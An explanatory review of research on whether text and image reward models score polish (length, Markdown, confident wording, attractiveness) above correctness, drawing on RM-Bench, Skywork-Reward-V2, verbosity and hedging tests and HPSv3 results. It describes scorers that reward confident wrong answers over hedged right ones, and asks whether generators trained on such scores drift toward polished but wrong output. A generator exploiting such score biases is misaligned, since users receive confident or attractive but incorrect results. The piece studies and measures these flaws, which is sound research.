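# Whether reward models for text and images favour polish over correctness

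## How reward models score text and images

A reward model is a neural network that gives a piece of text or an image a single score, which should predict how much people would prefer it to the alternatives. Developers of chatbots and image generators build reward models because human judgement is slow and expensive. People compare pairs of outputs, the network learns to reproduce their choices, and developers then use its scores in place of new human judgements.

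People's choices depend on presentation as well as substance. Text reward models often give higher scores to longer answers regardless of how useful they are, and image reward models sometimes score the prettier of two pictures higher when the plainer one fits the prompt better. The two kinds of model are built in similar ways, which raises the question of whether this is one problem or two.

### What developers do with the score

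The best-known use of reward models is in training. A generator (called the "policy" in reinforcement learning) produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the generator to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for changing the generator too much from its version before this training. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) describes this method for images, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes nearly the same one for language models.

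Developers can also use a reward model without changing the generator, which takes less compute. In best-of-n sampling, they generate several outputs for one prompt and keep the one with the highest score. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) tested this method with several image scorers. In 85.1% of comparisons, people preferred images selected with the team's own scorer, PickScore, to those selected with an aesthetic predictor, which rates an image without using the prompt.

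Developers also use scores to filter training data. LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets, ran an aesthetic predictor over billions of web images and kept about 1.2 billion that had English captions and a score of at least 4.5. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* how Stability AI then pretrained the earliest versions of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on that collection. A scorer used to filter pretraining data influences the generator before anyone compares its outputs.

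Researchers also rank image generators by their average score on a fixed list of prompts. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) ranked six generators this way and got the same order as human judges, though six is a small number and the judges were the paper's own authors. According to *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026), earlier work on aligning image generators used existing scorers without evaluating them systematically.

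### The Bradley–Terry model

Most of these scorers learn from preference pairs: two outputs for the same prompt, with a label for the one that a person chose. The standard way to get from labels to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It makes the chance that a person prefers A to B depend only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

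Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Training minimises the following loss, averaged over all the pairs:

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

If a reward model gives answer A 1.5 and answer B 0.5, the difference is 1, so the predicted chance that a person picks A is about 0.73. If the person picks A, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the person picks B, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31, and its gradient with respect to the gap between the scores is about 2.7 times as large. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same probabilities, because a score is only meaningful relative to the score of another output for the same prompt.

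The label records which output won, but not why. If output A was both correct and well laid out, the network can reduce the loss by raising its score for either quality, and there is no way to tell from this pair which one mattered to the rater. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, therefore treats the formula as a useful approximation and doesn't claim that human values are a single number. The score reflects whatever criteria the raters used on the pairs they judged.

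### The usual text scorer

A text reward model is normally a language model with a linear layer added. The language model reads the prompt and the answer, and the linear layer converts the model's internal state at the last token into a score. Training with the Bradley–Terry loss adjusts both the layer and the language model, usually in a single pass over the data because more passes tend to overfit.

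In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) followed this recipe without changing the loss. They trained eight scorers, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on 26 million pairs. People labelled a small part of the data under a strict protocol that required a web search for factual claims, and language models did the rest of the labelling and sorting. On separate tests, the 8-billion-parameter scorer built on the Qwen3 language model got 70.6 for agreement with human preferences and 75.1 for objective correctness. Their previous 27-billion-parameter scorer had reached 94.3 on RewardBench, for a time the standard test, but only 67.6 on RM-Bench, which checks for style bias among other things, so a high score on a general benchmark is weak evidence about how a scorer handles style.

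The labels largely determine what the score measures, and nothing in this design ties it to taste. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that one can train the same network with the same loss on pairs of right and wrong solutions.

### The main image scorers

The LAION aesthetic predictor, from 2022, differs most from the text pattern because it takes in only the image and learned from ratings instead of pairs. It builds on CLIP, an OpenAI network that maps images and captions to vectors in one space, so that an image lies near the captions that fit it. A small network on top uses the image's CLIP vector to predict the answer to LAION's question, "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?"

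About 60% of the predictor's training images were photographs from an English-language photo contest site. Most of the others were AI-generated images that 294 enthusiasts had rated. Taylor and colleagues ran the predictor on 81,444 artworks, and the results show fairly concretely what "conventional beauty" means. Of 214 works by Edouard Cortès, a painter of Paris street scenes, 208 scored 6.5 or more, compared with one of 762 Picassos. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings reached 6. Voters on the contest site had disagreed most about unconventional photographs, but the predictor was trained on average ratings, which don't record that disagreement.

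The other scorers in common use also take in the prompt. Researchers call them human-preference scorers because they learned from people's choices between images. PickScore and HPSv2 both start from CLIP, and each scales the inner product of the prompt's vector and the image's vector. Before fine-tuning, that product measures how well the image matches the prompt. Fine-tuning can reward beauty only by shifting the vectors so that attractive images are closer to the prompts. With two images and a clear winner, the loss reduces to the Bradley–Terry loss used for text, though it is written differently. For PickScore, Kirstain and colleagues also kept ties, with a target of one half for each image.

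ImageReward starts from BLIP, another network for images and text. It combines the features of the prompt and the image through cross-attention, and a small network then computes the score, so the comparison isn't limited to a single dot product of two vectors. HPSv3 is the closest to a text reward model because it puts a scoring head on Qwen2-VL, a language model that also accepts images.

| Scorer | Takes in | Base model | Preference data |
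|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic predictor | Image only | CLIP | 428,632 images with ratings |
| PickScore | Prompt and image | CLIP | 583,747 choices by 4,375 users of a web app |
| ImageReward | Prompt and image | BLIP | 136,892 pairs from trained annotators |
| HPSv2 | Prompt and image | CLIP | 798,090 choices from a team of 57 contractors |
| HPSv3 | Prompt and image | Qwen2-VL (7 billion parameters) | 1.17 million comparisons |

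HPSv3 also changes the loss. It predicts a mean score and a spread for each image, then averages the Bradley–Terry probability over the two images' score distributions to reduce the effect of doubtful labels. Most of the gain in accuracy, however, came from the larger base model. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracy on its own test set of 63.5% with CLIP and 76.3% with Qwen2-VL and an ordinary ranking loss. The new loss raised it to 76.9%.

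Ma and colleagues included real photographs in that dataset to mark the upper end of quality. They chose these with an aesthetic predictor, keeping the top 10% in each subject category. People labelled the resulting pairs, but the real photographs they saw had already been selected automatically for attractiveness.

Among newer scorers, *DiT-Reward* (2026) uses the image generator itself as the base model, on the reasoning that a network able to draw a scene must represent both how it looks and how well it fits the prompt. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a Bradley–Terry scorer built on about 5 million votes on images from more than 100 generators. The paper acknowledges that this score captures overall preference but does not explicitly measure whether the image follows the prompt, and adds separate scores for that.

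### Polish and correctness

Polish means features of presentation. In text, these are length, formatting and a confident tone. Length and formatting are easy to count. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures length in characters and formatting by the number of line breaks and bold markers. It also counts exclamation marks, since scorers can favour openings such as "Sure!". Confidence is harder to measure. *BiasReducer* (2026) treats a scorer's preference for assertive wording as a bias when the assertiveness does not reflect correctness. In images, polish means beauty, colour, lighting and finish.

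Correctness in text means the answer is true or solves the task, while in images it means the picture shows what the prompt asked for, without structural errors. Xu and colleagues list the typical failures in images: wrong numbers of objects, wrong attributes or relations, and bodies with distorted, missing or duplicated limbs.

Polish and correctness are harder to separate in images than in text. A false date doesn't make a paragraph look less polished, but a hand with six fingers is both wrong and ugly, and a rater may reject it for either reason.

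Polish is also often part of what the user wants. A reader who asks for a comparison of five laptops is better off with a table, and a hard question may need a long answer. Users of image models ask for polish outright. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found that 28.5% of the prompts in DiffusionDB, a large collection of real user prompts, contain the word "artstation", the name of a site where digital artists show their work. About 15% name the fantasy illustrator Greg Rutkowski. A plain snapshot is arguably an incorrect response to such a prompt. The HPSv2 team had ChatGPT remove most of these style words before generating images and collecting choices, so a rater who picked the glossier image was following personal taste or the rating guidelines more than any request in the prompt.

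The LAION predictor has no access to the prompt, so its accuracy gives a rough measure of how far attractiveness alone predicts people's choices. On the HPSv2 test set it picked the preferred image 76.8% of the time, ahead of ImageReward at 74.0% and close to the 78.1% rate at which two people agreed. On PickScore's test set it got 56.8%, which is no better than guessing under that test's rule for ties. The images probably explain part of the difference. The HPSv2 test set mixes nine generators of very uneven quality, and a weak generator's picture is likely to be both uglier and less faithful to the prompt. A scorer can therefore do well there on looks alone, without handling cases where looks and correctness conflict.

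### Three separate claims

Discussions of this bias tend to run together three claims that need different evidence.

The mildest version of the claim is that *the score rises with polish when correctness is fixed*. It can be tested by changing an output's style while keeping its substance the same. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains how RM-Bench does this for text. A language model rewrites each right and wrong answer in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Pairing each version of the right answer with each version of the wrong one gives nine combinations, which fall into three groups. In the Easy group the right answer has the more elaborate style, in the Normal group the styles match, and in the Hard group the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. If style had no effect on the score, accuracy would be the same in all three groups.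 A drop from Easy to Hard therefore shows an effect of style, although a shortened answer may also lose some useful content. Even a clear effect need not be a fault, since users may well want the better laid out of two correct answers.

A stronger claim is that *polish outweighs correctness in conflict pairs*, meaning pairs in which the more polished output is the less correct one. Consider a hypothetical scorer that adds 2 points for a correct answer and 0.5 for each step of polish. If the wrong answer has one extra step of polish, the correct answer leads by 1.5 points and its predicted chance of being preferred is 82%. If the wrong answer has five extra steps, the correct answer trails by 0.5 points and its chance falls to 38%. The scorer is equally sensitive to polish in both cases, but it favours the more polished answer only in the second. Results on conflict pairs therefore depend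 heavily on how large a gap in polish the test's makers built in.

On RM-Bench, accuracy below 50% in the Hard group would mean that the scorer usually gives the wrong answer the higher score. Errors in the Normal group show how many of those mistakes it would make anyway. For images, Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore often chose more attractive images than plain CLIP did, "at times, at the cost of faithfulness to the prompt". Polish outweighed correctness in those cases, but the team saw this by looking through examples and gave no count. *BiasReducer* collects 1,000 chatbot comparisons in which people chose the shorter answer over one at least 1.3 times as long, and the chosen answer was no more heavily formatted. These resemble conflict pairs, but they set style against human preference, and the preferred answer may not have been the correct one.

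The claim that matters most in practice is that *training on the score makes outputs less correct*. Testing it requires measuring the correctness of the generator's outputs before and after training, with something other than the score. Results on fixed pairs can neither confirm it nor rule it out. The imaginary scorer above still rewards correctness, so training on it would make outputs less correct only where polish and correctness conflict, for instance if a longer answer contains more statements that can be false, or if a tidier composition leaves out an object the prompt asked for. Conversely, a scorer that does well on every available conflict pair may still fail in training, because the generator can move towards outputs unlike anything in those pairs.

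## Text reward models: length, formatting and confidence against correctness

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) measures how much style affects a reward model's choice between a right answer and a wrong one. Older benchmarks such as RewardBench often took the better answer from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model, so a reward model could score well by recognising the strong model's style. *RM-Bench* removed that clue by having GPT-4o write both answers to every prompt except the harmful ones.

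### How RM-Bench works

The benchmark has 183 chat prompts, 529 maths problems, 228 programming tasks and 441 safety prompts. For each chat prompt, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer and then inserted a factual error into it, and people checked both versions. For each maths problem and programming task, the team sampled several answers and used known solutions and unit tests to pick one right and one wrong. The safety prompts include harmful requests, where the right answer is a refusal, and harmless requests that sound alarming, where a refusal is wrong.

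GPT-4o writes long answers with Markdown formatting by default, so its original answers serve as the most elaborate style. It then removed the formatting to make a detailed plain-text version, and summarised that version to make a short one. The nine pairings fall into the Easy, Normal and Hard groups as follows:

| | Wrong: short | Wrong: detailed | Wrong: detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
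| **Right: short** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Right: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Right: detailed with Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Each cell's accuracy is the share of prompts for which the right answer gets the higher score. Easy, Normal and Hard accuracy are each the average of three cells. The official scoring code, as *Patterning in Practice* describes it, weights the four domains equally, so one chat prompt counts almost three times as much as one maths problem.

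Liu, Yao and colleagues illustrate the problem with three answers to a question about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat is both alive and dead until someone looks. The correct answer names quantum superposition as the idea behind it. A wrong answer replaces "superposition" with "entanglement" and is otherwise identical. Another wrong answer makes the same mistake and adds a closing clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics. A reward model called URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave these answers 4.48, 4.47 and 4.66. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the differences into probabilities that a person would prefer the correct answer:

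$$P(\text{correct} \succ \text{wrong, same length}) = \sigma(4.48 - 4.47) = \sigma(0.01) \approx 0.502$$

$$P(\text{correct} \succ \text{wrong, longer}) = \sigma(4.48 - 4.66) = \sigma(-0.18) \approx 0.455$$

The factual error lowered the score by 0.01 points and the extra clause raised it by 0.19. Both probabilities are close to 50%, but RM-Bench only checks which score is higher, so it counts one pair as correct and the other as a mistake. It therefore measures how often style changes the scorer's choice, not how much style changes the score.

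The gap in length also varies between domains. In chat, the short correct answers average 40 tokens and the detailed wrong ones 406. In code, the averages are 503 and 623, probably because the program takes up most of the answer. A Hard pair is therefore a far more extreme test of length in chat than in code.

The rewriting also doesn't completely separate style from substance. In one programming example, the short wrong answer only calls Python's rounding function. The detailed version adds a false statement about how that function rounds halves, so a scorer that checked facts would have more reason to reject it. The benchmark varies length and Markdown but not confidence. Its styles also don't include bare code without explanation, which the team noticed one scorer strongly preferred.

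### RM-Bench results since 2024

The best-known figure from the 2024 paper is the 46.6% Hard accuracy of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the best overall average of the nearly 40 scorers tested. Guessing would be expected to give 50%. Nvidia's Nemotron-340B-Reward did better on Hard that year, at 56.1%, but 13 of the 20 scorers with the highest overall averages fell below 50% in that group.

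The top scorer's Hard accuracy averaged 46.6% over the four domains, but it was only 33.9% in chat, 28.4% in maths and 30.7% in code. Its accuracy must therefore have been about 93% in safety, where a refusal looks very different from harmful instructions. In the other three domains, it gave the more elaborate wrong answer the higher score about two times in three.

Some reward models measured little except style. Liu, Yao and colleagues tested four that shared a base model but were trained on different data, with 60,000 preference pairs each. One, trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare anonymous chatbots, got 87.0% in the Easy group, 54.2% in Normal and 15.5% in Hard. The Normal result shows that it could barely tell a right answer from a wrong one when the styles matched. Another, trained on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human judgements on helpfulness and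 harmlessness, got 69.2%, 61.4% and 49.7%. Since the base model was the same, the difference came from the data.

Hard accuracy rose sharply in 2025 with the Skywork-Reward-V2 scorers of Liu, Zeng and colleagues. The table compares some of them with older scorers.

| Scorer | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B (2024) | 92.2 | 76.5 | 47.8 |
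| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B (2024) | 92.1 | 80.0 | 54.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 91.5 | 84.1 | 67.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 |

The last scorer in the table, an experimental version trained on additional pairs, loses only 3.4 points between Normal and Hard, so the style differences that RM-Bench tests barely affect its score. The 46.6% figure from 2024 therefore no longer describes the best text scorers.

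Six of the eight Skywork-Reward-V2 scorers still lose between 15 and 24 points from Normal to Hard. Liu, Zeng and colleagues point out that the gap shrinks as the models grow, but size can't be the whole explanation. The Qwen3 and Llama versions with 8 billion parameters learned from the same pairs, yet the Qwen3 version scores 70.1% on Hard and the Llama version 86.5%. Something about the base model also matters, but the paper doesn't identify what.

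Results from 2026 are harder to compare. *RightDiff* (2026) averages its RM-Bench accuracy over the three groups, which hides the effect of style. *BiasReducer* reports Hard scores of 44.6% to 60.0% for five scorers, and 66.9% for its best corrected scorer. All are well below the 93.5% from 2025, but the five scorers are older or smaller models, so these figures don't mean the best scorers have got worse.

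Small differences between papers mean little, because two papers can report quite different scores for the same model. In the Hard group, the RM-Bench paper reports 45.1% for InternLM2-7B and 34.9% for RM-Mistral-7B, while *BiasReducer* reports 58.3% and 44.6%. Different ways of averaging may account for some of this. A gain of five points across two papers could easily be an artefact, but the jump from about 50% to about 90% is far too large for such differences to explain.

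### Longer answers that are still right

A high Hard score may mean that the scorer has become better at recognising correct answers, or that it has started to penalise elaborate ones. The elaborate answer in the Hard group is always wrong, so penalising length also raises accuracy there.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested length separately from correctness. They used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, because a correct solution can grow much longer and remain correct. A language model with 8 billion parameters attempted each problem 100 times. For each problem, the team took one correct solution and one incorrect solution, which averaged 171 and 184 words respectively. They then had the model rewrite the correct solution at two to three times the length without changing the answer. These verbose solutions averaged 477 words.

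For each problem, each scorer then compared the wrong solution with the concise correct one and, separately, with the verbose correct one. If length had no effect on these comparisons, accuracy would be the same in both.

| Scorer | Concise correct answer wins | Verbose correct answer wins | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (OpenAssistant, 2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
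| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| Allen Institute's Llama-3.1-8B scorer | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

The DeBERTa scorer, the oldest of the five, has the familiar bias towards longer answers. It scored 49.5% on concise answers, no better than chance. It reached 83.7% on verbose answers only because the correct solution was the longer one. If the team had lengthened the wrong solution instead, the scorer would presumably have chosen that.

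The four newer scorers, by contrast, choose the right answer less often when it is long, although they are much better at telling right from wrong. The Allen Institute's scorer falls from 81% to 56%, not far above guessing, even though the long solution reaches the same correct mathematical result.

### Why this is overcorrection

The newer results are hard to read as an improvement, because the test compares a correct answer with a shorter wrong one. Few people who want a maths problem solved would accept a wrong answer because it is 300 words shorter. If both answers were correct, a scorer that marks down padding could fairly reflect readers' taste, since they often prefer a short solution to a padded one.

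Fein and colleagues accept that scorers may consider length, but hold that length alone should not make a scorer choose a wrong answer over a right one. A neutral scorer would show no change between the two columns of the table. The newer scorers show a fall of 7.5 to 25 points, so length still distorts their choices, but in the opposite direction from before. The team attributes this overcorrection to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for longer answers.

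The measurement is limited by its verbose solutions, which an 8-billion-parameter model wrote. Any errors in the added steps would justify lower scores. The test also covers only school maths and never pairs a long wrong answer with a short right one, where a scorer that penalises length would have an advantage. Overcorrecting for length does harm on problems whose correct solution needs to be long.

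Comparing Easy and Hard scores on RM-Bench can reveal the same problem. In the 2024 results, SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, a chat model also used as a scorer, had a Hard accuracy of 69.4%, far above most of its rivals, but an Easy accuracy of only 57.5%. It did worse when the right answer was the more elaborate one, which is the reverse of the usual bias. Ranking scorers by Hard accuracy alone would have put it near the top.

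Methods that correct a trained reward model for length can produce the same pattern. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* found that existing corrections consistently raised Hard accuracy on RM-Bench and lowered Easy accuracy. Some of the apparent gain in robustness therefore came from trading errors on Hard pairs for errors on Easy pairs.

### The same scorer can lean both ways

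The results for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B seem to conflict. On RM-Bench, its accuracy is higher when the right answer is more elaborate (97.0% against 86.5%), which suggests a mild preference for elaborate answers. On GSM8K, however, it does worse when the right answer is longer.

How the teams made their long and short answers probably explains much of this. RM-Bench's short answers are summaries of full ones, so they may lack useful explanation. Fein and colleagues made their long answers by padding complete solutions, so these contain more words but little more information. A scorer that rewards information and penalises padding would behave as this one does. The two tests also differ in subject matter, and only RM-Bench varies formatting.

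Scores still tend to rise with length on more varied material. On RewardBench 2, a newer version of RewardBench, Fein and colleagues found positive rank correlations between score and length for all five scorers, from 0.27 for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B to 0.61 for DeBERTa. These figures pool answers to different prompts and don't hold quality constant, so part of the correlation may arise because longer answers are better. When the team sampled 64 answers to each prompt and compared only answers to the same prompt, the average correlation on open-ended chat prompts was much weaker, about 0.10 in absolute value.

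*BiasReducer* sets a harsher test of 1,000 chatbot comparisons in which people chose the much shorter answer. The 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 scorer agreed with them in only 22.9% of these comparisons, although it scored 60.0% on the Hard group of RM-Bench. Average agreement across the five scorers was 32.8%.

That figure somewhat overstates the fault. Some of those votes against length will be careless or unusual, so even a scorer that predicted typical preferences perfectly would disagree with a number of them. Still, InternLM2-7B agreed with the voters on 50.7% of the same pairs, so noisy votes can't explain all of the Skywork scorer's disagreement.

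A single number therefore can't describe a scorer's length bias. Training with one of these scorers might make a maths model's solutions too terse but a general chatbot's answers too long.

### Hedged answers

Confidence is a different case, because the newer scorers haven't overcorrected for it. Their bias is larger than the old one's.

Fein and colleagues took questions from four sources: multiple-choice maths, the MMLU exam questions, the general-knowledge set PlausibleQA, and BIG-bench, a mixed collection of reasoning tasks. They wrote each answer in two forms. The direct form was "The answer is", followed by the answer. The hedged form began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". On their account, a scorer that is able to judge the answers should rank them like this:

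$$r(\text{correct}) \ge r(\text{correct, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong})$$

Most importantly, a correct answer should rank above a wrong one, whether or not it is hedged. Among correct answers, a direct one should rank higher because it is more useful than a hesitant one. If both answers are wrong, the hedged one should rank higher because it at least warns the reader.

The scorers often broke this last rule. When only the correct answer was hedged, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points, enough to take a scorer from 80% to about 57%. The drop was 9.4 points for DeBERTa and between 22.6 and 30.6 points for the four newer scorers.

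Each strict conflict pair tested polish against correctness by matching a confident wrong answer with a hedged correct one. The wrong answer scored higher more often in 15 of the 20 combinations of scorer and question set. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which then led the RewardBench 2 ranking, gave the correct answer the higher score in only 26.5% of the maths questions, but in 66.8% of those from PlausibleQA.

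Hedging didn't help wrong answers either. On the maths questions, the same scorer rated a hedged wrong answer above the identical answer without a hedge in only 0.7% of cases. The only exception was the Allen Institute's scorer on PlausibleQA, which rated the hedged version higher in 62.6% of cases. A language model trained on such scores would rarely be rewarded for expressing doubt when it was wrong.

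On the maths questions, the Skywork Llama scorer scored the direct correct answer above the hedged one every time, whether or not it could distinguish the right answer from the wrong one. The penalty therefore looks like a fixed response to the hedging phrase. In ordinary writing, a phrase like "I'm not entirely sure" probably does accompany weaker answers, so a scorer that can't judge the content could reasonably treat it as evidence. But if that explained the penalty, it should be much smaller where the scorer can recognise the right answer.

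In a related test, the team attached "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to each correct answer and recorded which label earned the highest score. Ideally, a scorer would favour "high" on questions it could answer and a lower label on the rest. The rank correlation between the favoured label and the scorer's own success was positive but weak for the best two scorers (0.35 for the Skywork Llama scorer and 0.27 for the Allen Institute's) and 0.18 or less for the other three.

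These results all come from tests with one hedging sentence and one set of labels, attached to very short answers. A long answer that flags one doubtful step might score better. Within those limits, the effect is large and appears in all five scorers.

Scores also depend on subtler aspects of style. Fein and colleagues measured how typical each answer was of one language model's writing, compared with that of nine others. The correlation with the score was weak on average, at around 0.1, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 in absolute value for individual language models. A reward model may therefore reward or penalise a particular language model's style even when length and formatting are the same.

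### Which of the three claims hold

When correctness is fixed, confidence is the kind of polish that most clearly raises scores. The effect of length is mixed, since newer scorers give padded maths solutions lower scores but still tend to score longer answers higher elsewhere. RM-Bench's Hard average varies Markdown only together with other features, so the published averages don't show the effect of formatting separately.

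Whether polish outweighs correctness in conflict pairs now depends on the scorer and the kind of polish. In 2024, length and formatting usually outweighed correctness. They usually do not for the two strongest Skywork-Reward-V2 scorers, which choose the right answer in 86.5% and 93.5% of Hard pairs. Confident wording still outweighs correctness for current scorers on most of the question sets tested.

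All these tests use fixed pairs, so they leave open whether training on the score makes outputs less correct. The closest evidence in RM-Bench is a comparison of language models trained with different scorers from one family. Models trained with scorers that did better on RM-Bench tended to do better on maths, code and safety tasks (correlation 0.55, p = 0.07). The corresponding correlation for RewardBench was 0.21, which makes RM-Bench a somewhat better guide to choosing a scorer.

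## Image reward models: beauty against the prompt

Users of image generators sometimes ask for a picture that most people would call ugly, such as a blurred photograph or an image with clashing colours or a frightened face. In these cases, the more beautiful image is less correct. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, built a test from such requests. Of all the tests of image scorers, it is the most similar to the Hard group of RM-Bench.

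### How the test works

The team started from 300 captions in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. For each caption they picked two to four visual qualities, such as lighting, colour or detail, from a list of 12. The list comes from VisionReward, an earlier scorer whose guidelines for human raters describe what a bad image looks like on each quality. A language model then worked those descriptions into the caption.

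An image generator then made one image from the original caption and one from the rewritten caption. Each scorer received both images with the rewritten caption, and the right choice was the image that better fitted that caption. In one example, the rewritten caption described a low-quality, noisy picture with poor lighting. HPSv3 gave 0.17 to the image that matched this description and 11.56 to the clean one. In a milder example, the scores were 11.89 and 14.56. Under the plain Bradley–Terry formula, even that gap of 2.67 would mean a 94% chance that people prefer the image that didn't match the caption.

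The table shows how often each model made the right choice. It includes MPS, a human-preference scorer from 2024, and GPT-5-Chat, a general chatbot from OpenAI. AUROC is a second measure of how well scores separate right from wrong. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Model | Type | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | Base model | 96.5% | 0.888 |
| CLIP | Base model | 91.3% | 0.810 |
| GPT-5-Chat | Chatbot model | 85.3% | not given |
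| PickScore | Human-preference scorer | 85.1% | 0.713 |
| HPS (first version) | Human-preference scorer | 83.5% | 0.650 |
| ImageReward | Human-preference scorer | 76.2% | 0.709 |
| MPS | Human-preference scorer | 70.6% | 0.580 |
| HPSv2.1 | Human-preference scorer | 56.5% | 0.534 |
| HPSv3 | Human-preference scorer | 38.1% | 0.385 |

The human-preference scorers differed by up to 47 percentage points in how often they chose an attractive image when the prompt asked for an ugly one, so no single conclusion applies to all of them. PickScore usually chose the ugly image. HPSv3 chose the attractive one in about 62% of pairs, and was the only scorer here to favour beauty over correctness in most pairs.

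The HPS series also got worse with each version, although HPSv3 is the largest of the three and predicts people's ordinary choices best. Guo and colleagues suspect that the cause is how HPSv3's makers filtered its training data. Annotators had to agree with professional artists 80% of the time, and training used only pairs on which confidence among annotators exceeded 95%. Unusual tastes show up mainly as disagreement, so this filter would remove them. The explanation is plausible, but nobody has retrained HPSv3 without the filter, and several other things changed between versions.

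### What preference training changed

BLIP and CLIP do better than every scorer in the table that learned from human preferences. Guo and colleagues conclude that these scorers' mistakes come from preference training, not from trouble understanding complicated prompts.

The evidence for this is strongest for ImageReward, which starts from BLIP and scores 20 points below it. The comparison is looser for PickScore and HPSv2.1, because they start from a larger version of CLIP than the one in the test. HPSv3 builds on Qwen2-VL, which isn't in the test. Its low accuracy may well come from its preference data too, but the table can't show that.

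The test also has an uneven mix of right answers. The published F1 scores, which depend on that mix, imply that the unattractive image was right in at least nine pairs out of ten. A scorer that always chose the unattractive image would therefore get at least 90%, just as a text scorer that penalises length can do well on RM-Bench's Hard group. AUROC doesn't reward choosing the same side every time. The base models still lead on that measure, but the first HPS looks much weaker than its 83.5% suggests.

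### Who decided which image was right

A language model produced the answer key, and the team dropped pairs that it called a tie. GPT-5-Chat agreed with the key only 85.3% of the time, about as often as PickScore did. Some of PickScore's apparent mistakes may therefore be errors in the key, or come from pairs in which neither image fitted the prompt much better than the other.

HPSv3's result is harder to explain by errors in the answer key. The key would have to be wrong in most of the pairs, but BLIP, CLIP and GPT-5-Chat each match it at least 85% of the time, even though they work quite differently from one another.

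Guo and colleagues say that this behaviour isn't a technical failure, since the scorers' makers set out to capture general preference. That seems right if most people would pick the clean image even after reading a request for a noisy one, because a scorer that picks it would then have predicted their choice correctly. But the test compares the score with the request and includes no human choices, so it can't show whether HPSv3 also predicts people badly.

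Even if a scorer correctly predicts what the average rater prefers, its score isn't safe to use as a general reward. These scorers take in the prompt, and developers use them to judge whether a generator did what the user asked. When the user has explicitly asked for something the average rater wouldn't choose, the score can favour the wrong image.

The test's requests are also extreme. They describe exactly what raters learned to mark down, so the images in each pair differ in polish about as much as possible. The accuracies are therefore weak evidence of how reward models judge ordinary requests, where the more faithful image often looks at least as good as the other.

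### Angry, frightened and sad faces

A second experiment avoids deliberately bad images. The team used Nano Banana, a Google image generator, to make a picture of a happy person and then change only the emotion to anger, fear or sadness. The prompt described the negative emotion, so the edited picture was the right answer, and guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Model | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
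|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 96% | 79% | 95% |
| HPSv2 | 70% | 64% | 88% |
| ImageReward | 55% | 49% | 77% |
| HPSv3 | 19% | 32% | 44% |

HPSv3 chose the happy face in 81% of cases where the prompt specified an angry one. In an example on Guo and colleagues' conference poster, it scored the happy version 14.6 and the angry, frightened and sad versions between 10.6 and 12.8.

This is better evidence than the first experiment that the bias extends beyond technical quality, because an angry face need not be blurred or badly lit. However, the happy picture was always the original and the others were edits, so any traces of editing would count against the right answer. Editing an angry face into a happy one would show whether such traces explain the result. BLIP's results at least show that the requested emotions were recognisable.

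### Real photographs and paintings

Generated pictures of "bad" photography might score poorly because of flaws in the generation rather than the intended effects. To rule this out, Guo and colleagues also collected 2,928 real photographs with deliberate effects such as painterly blur and ghostly, dreamlike shapes. They report that HPSv3 and ImageReward score such photographs far below zero. For example, ImageReward gave one with painterly blur a score of −8.64.

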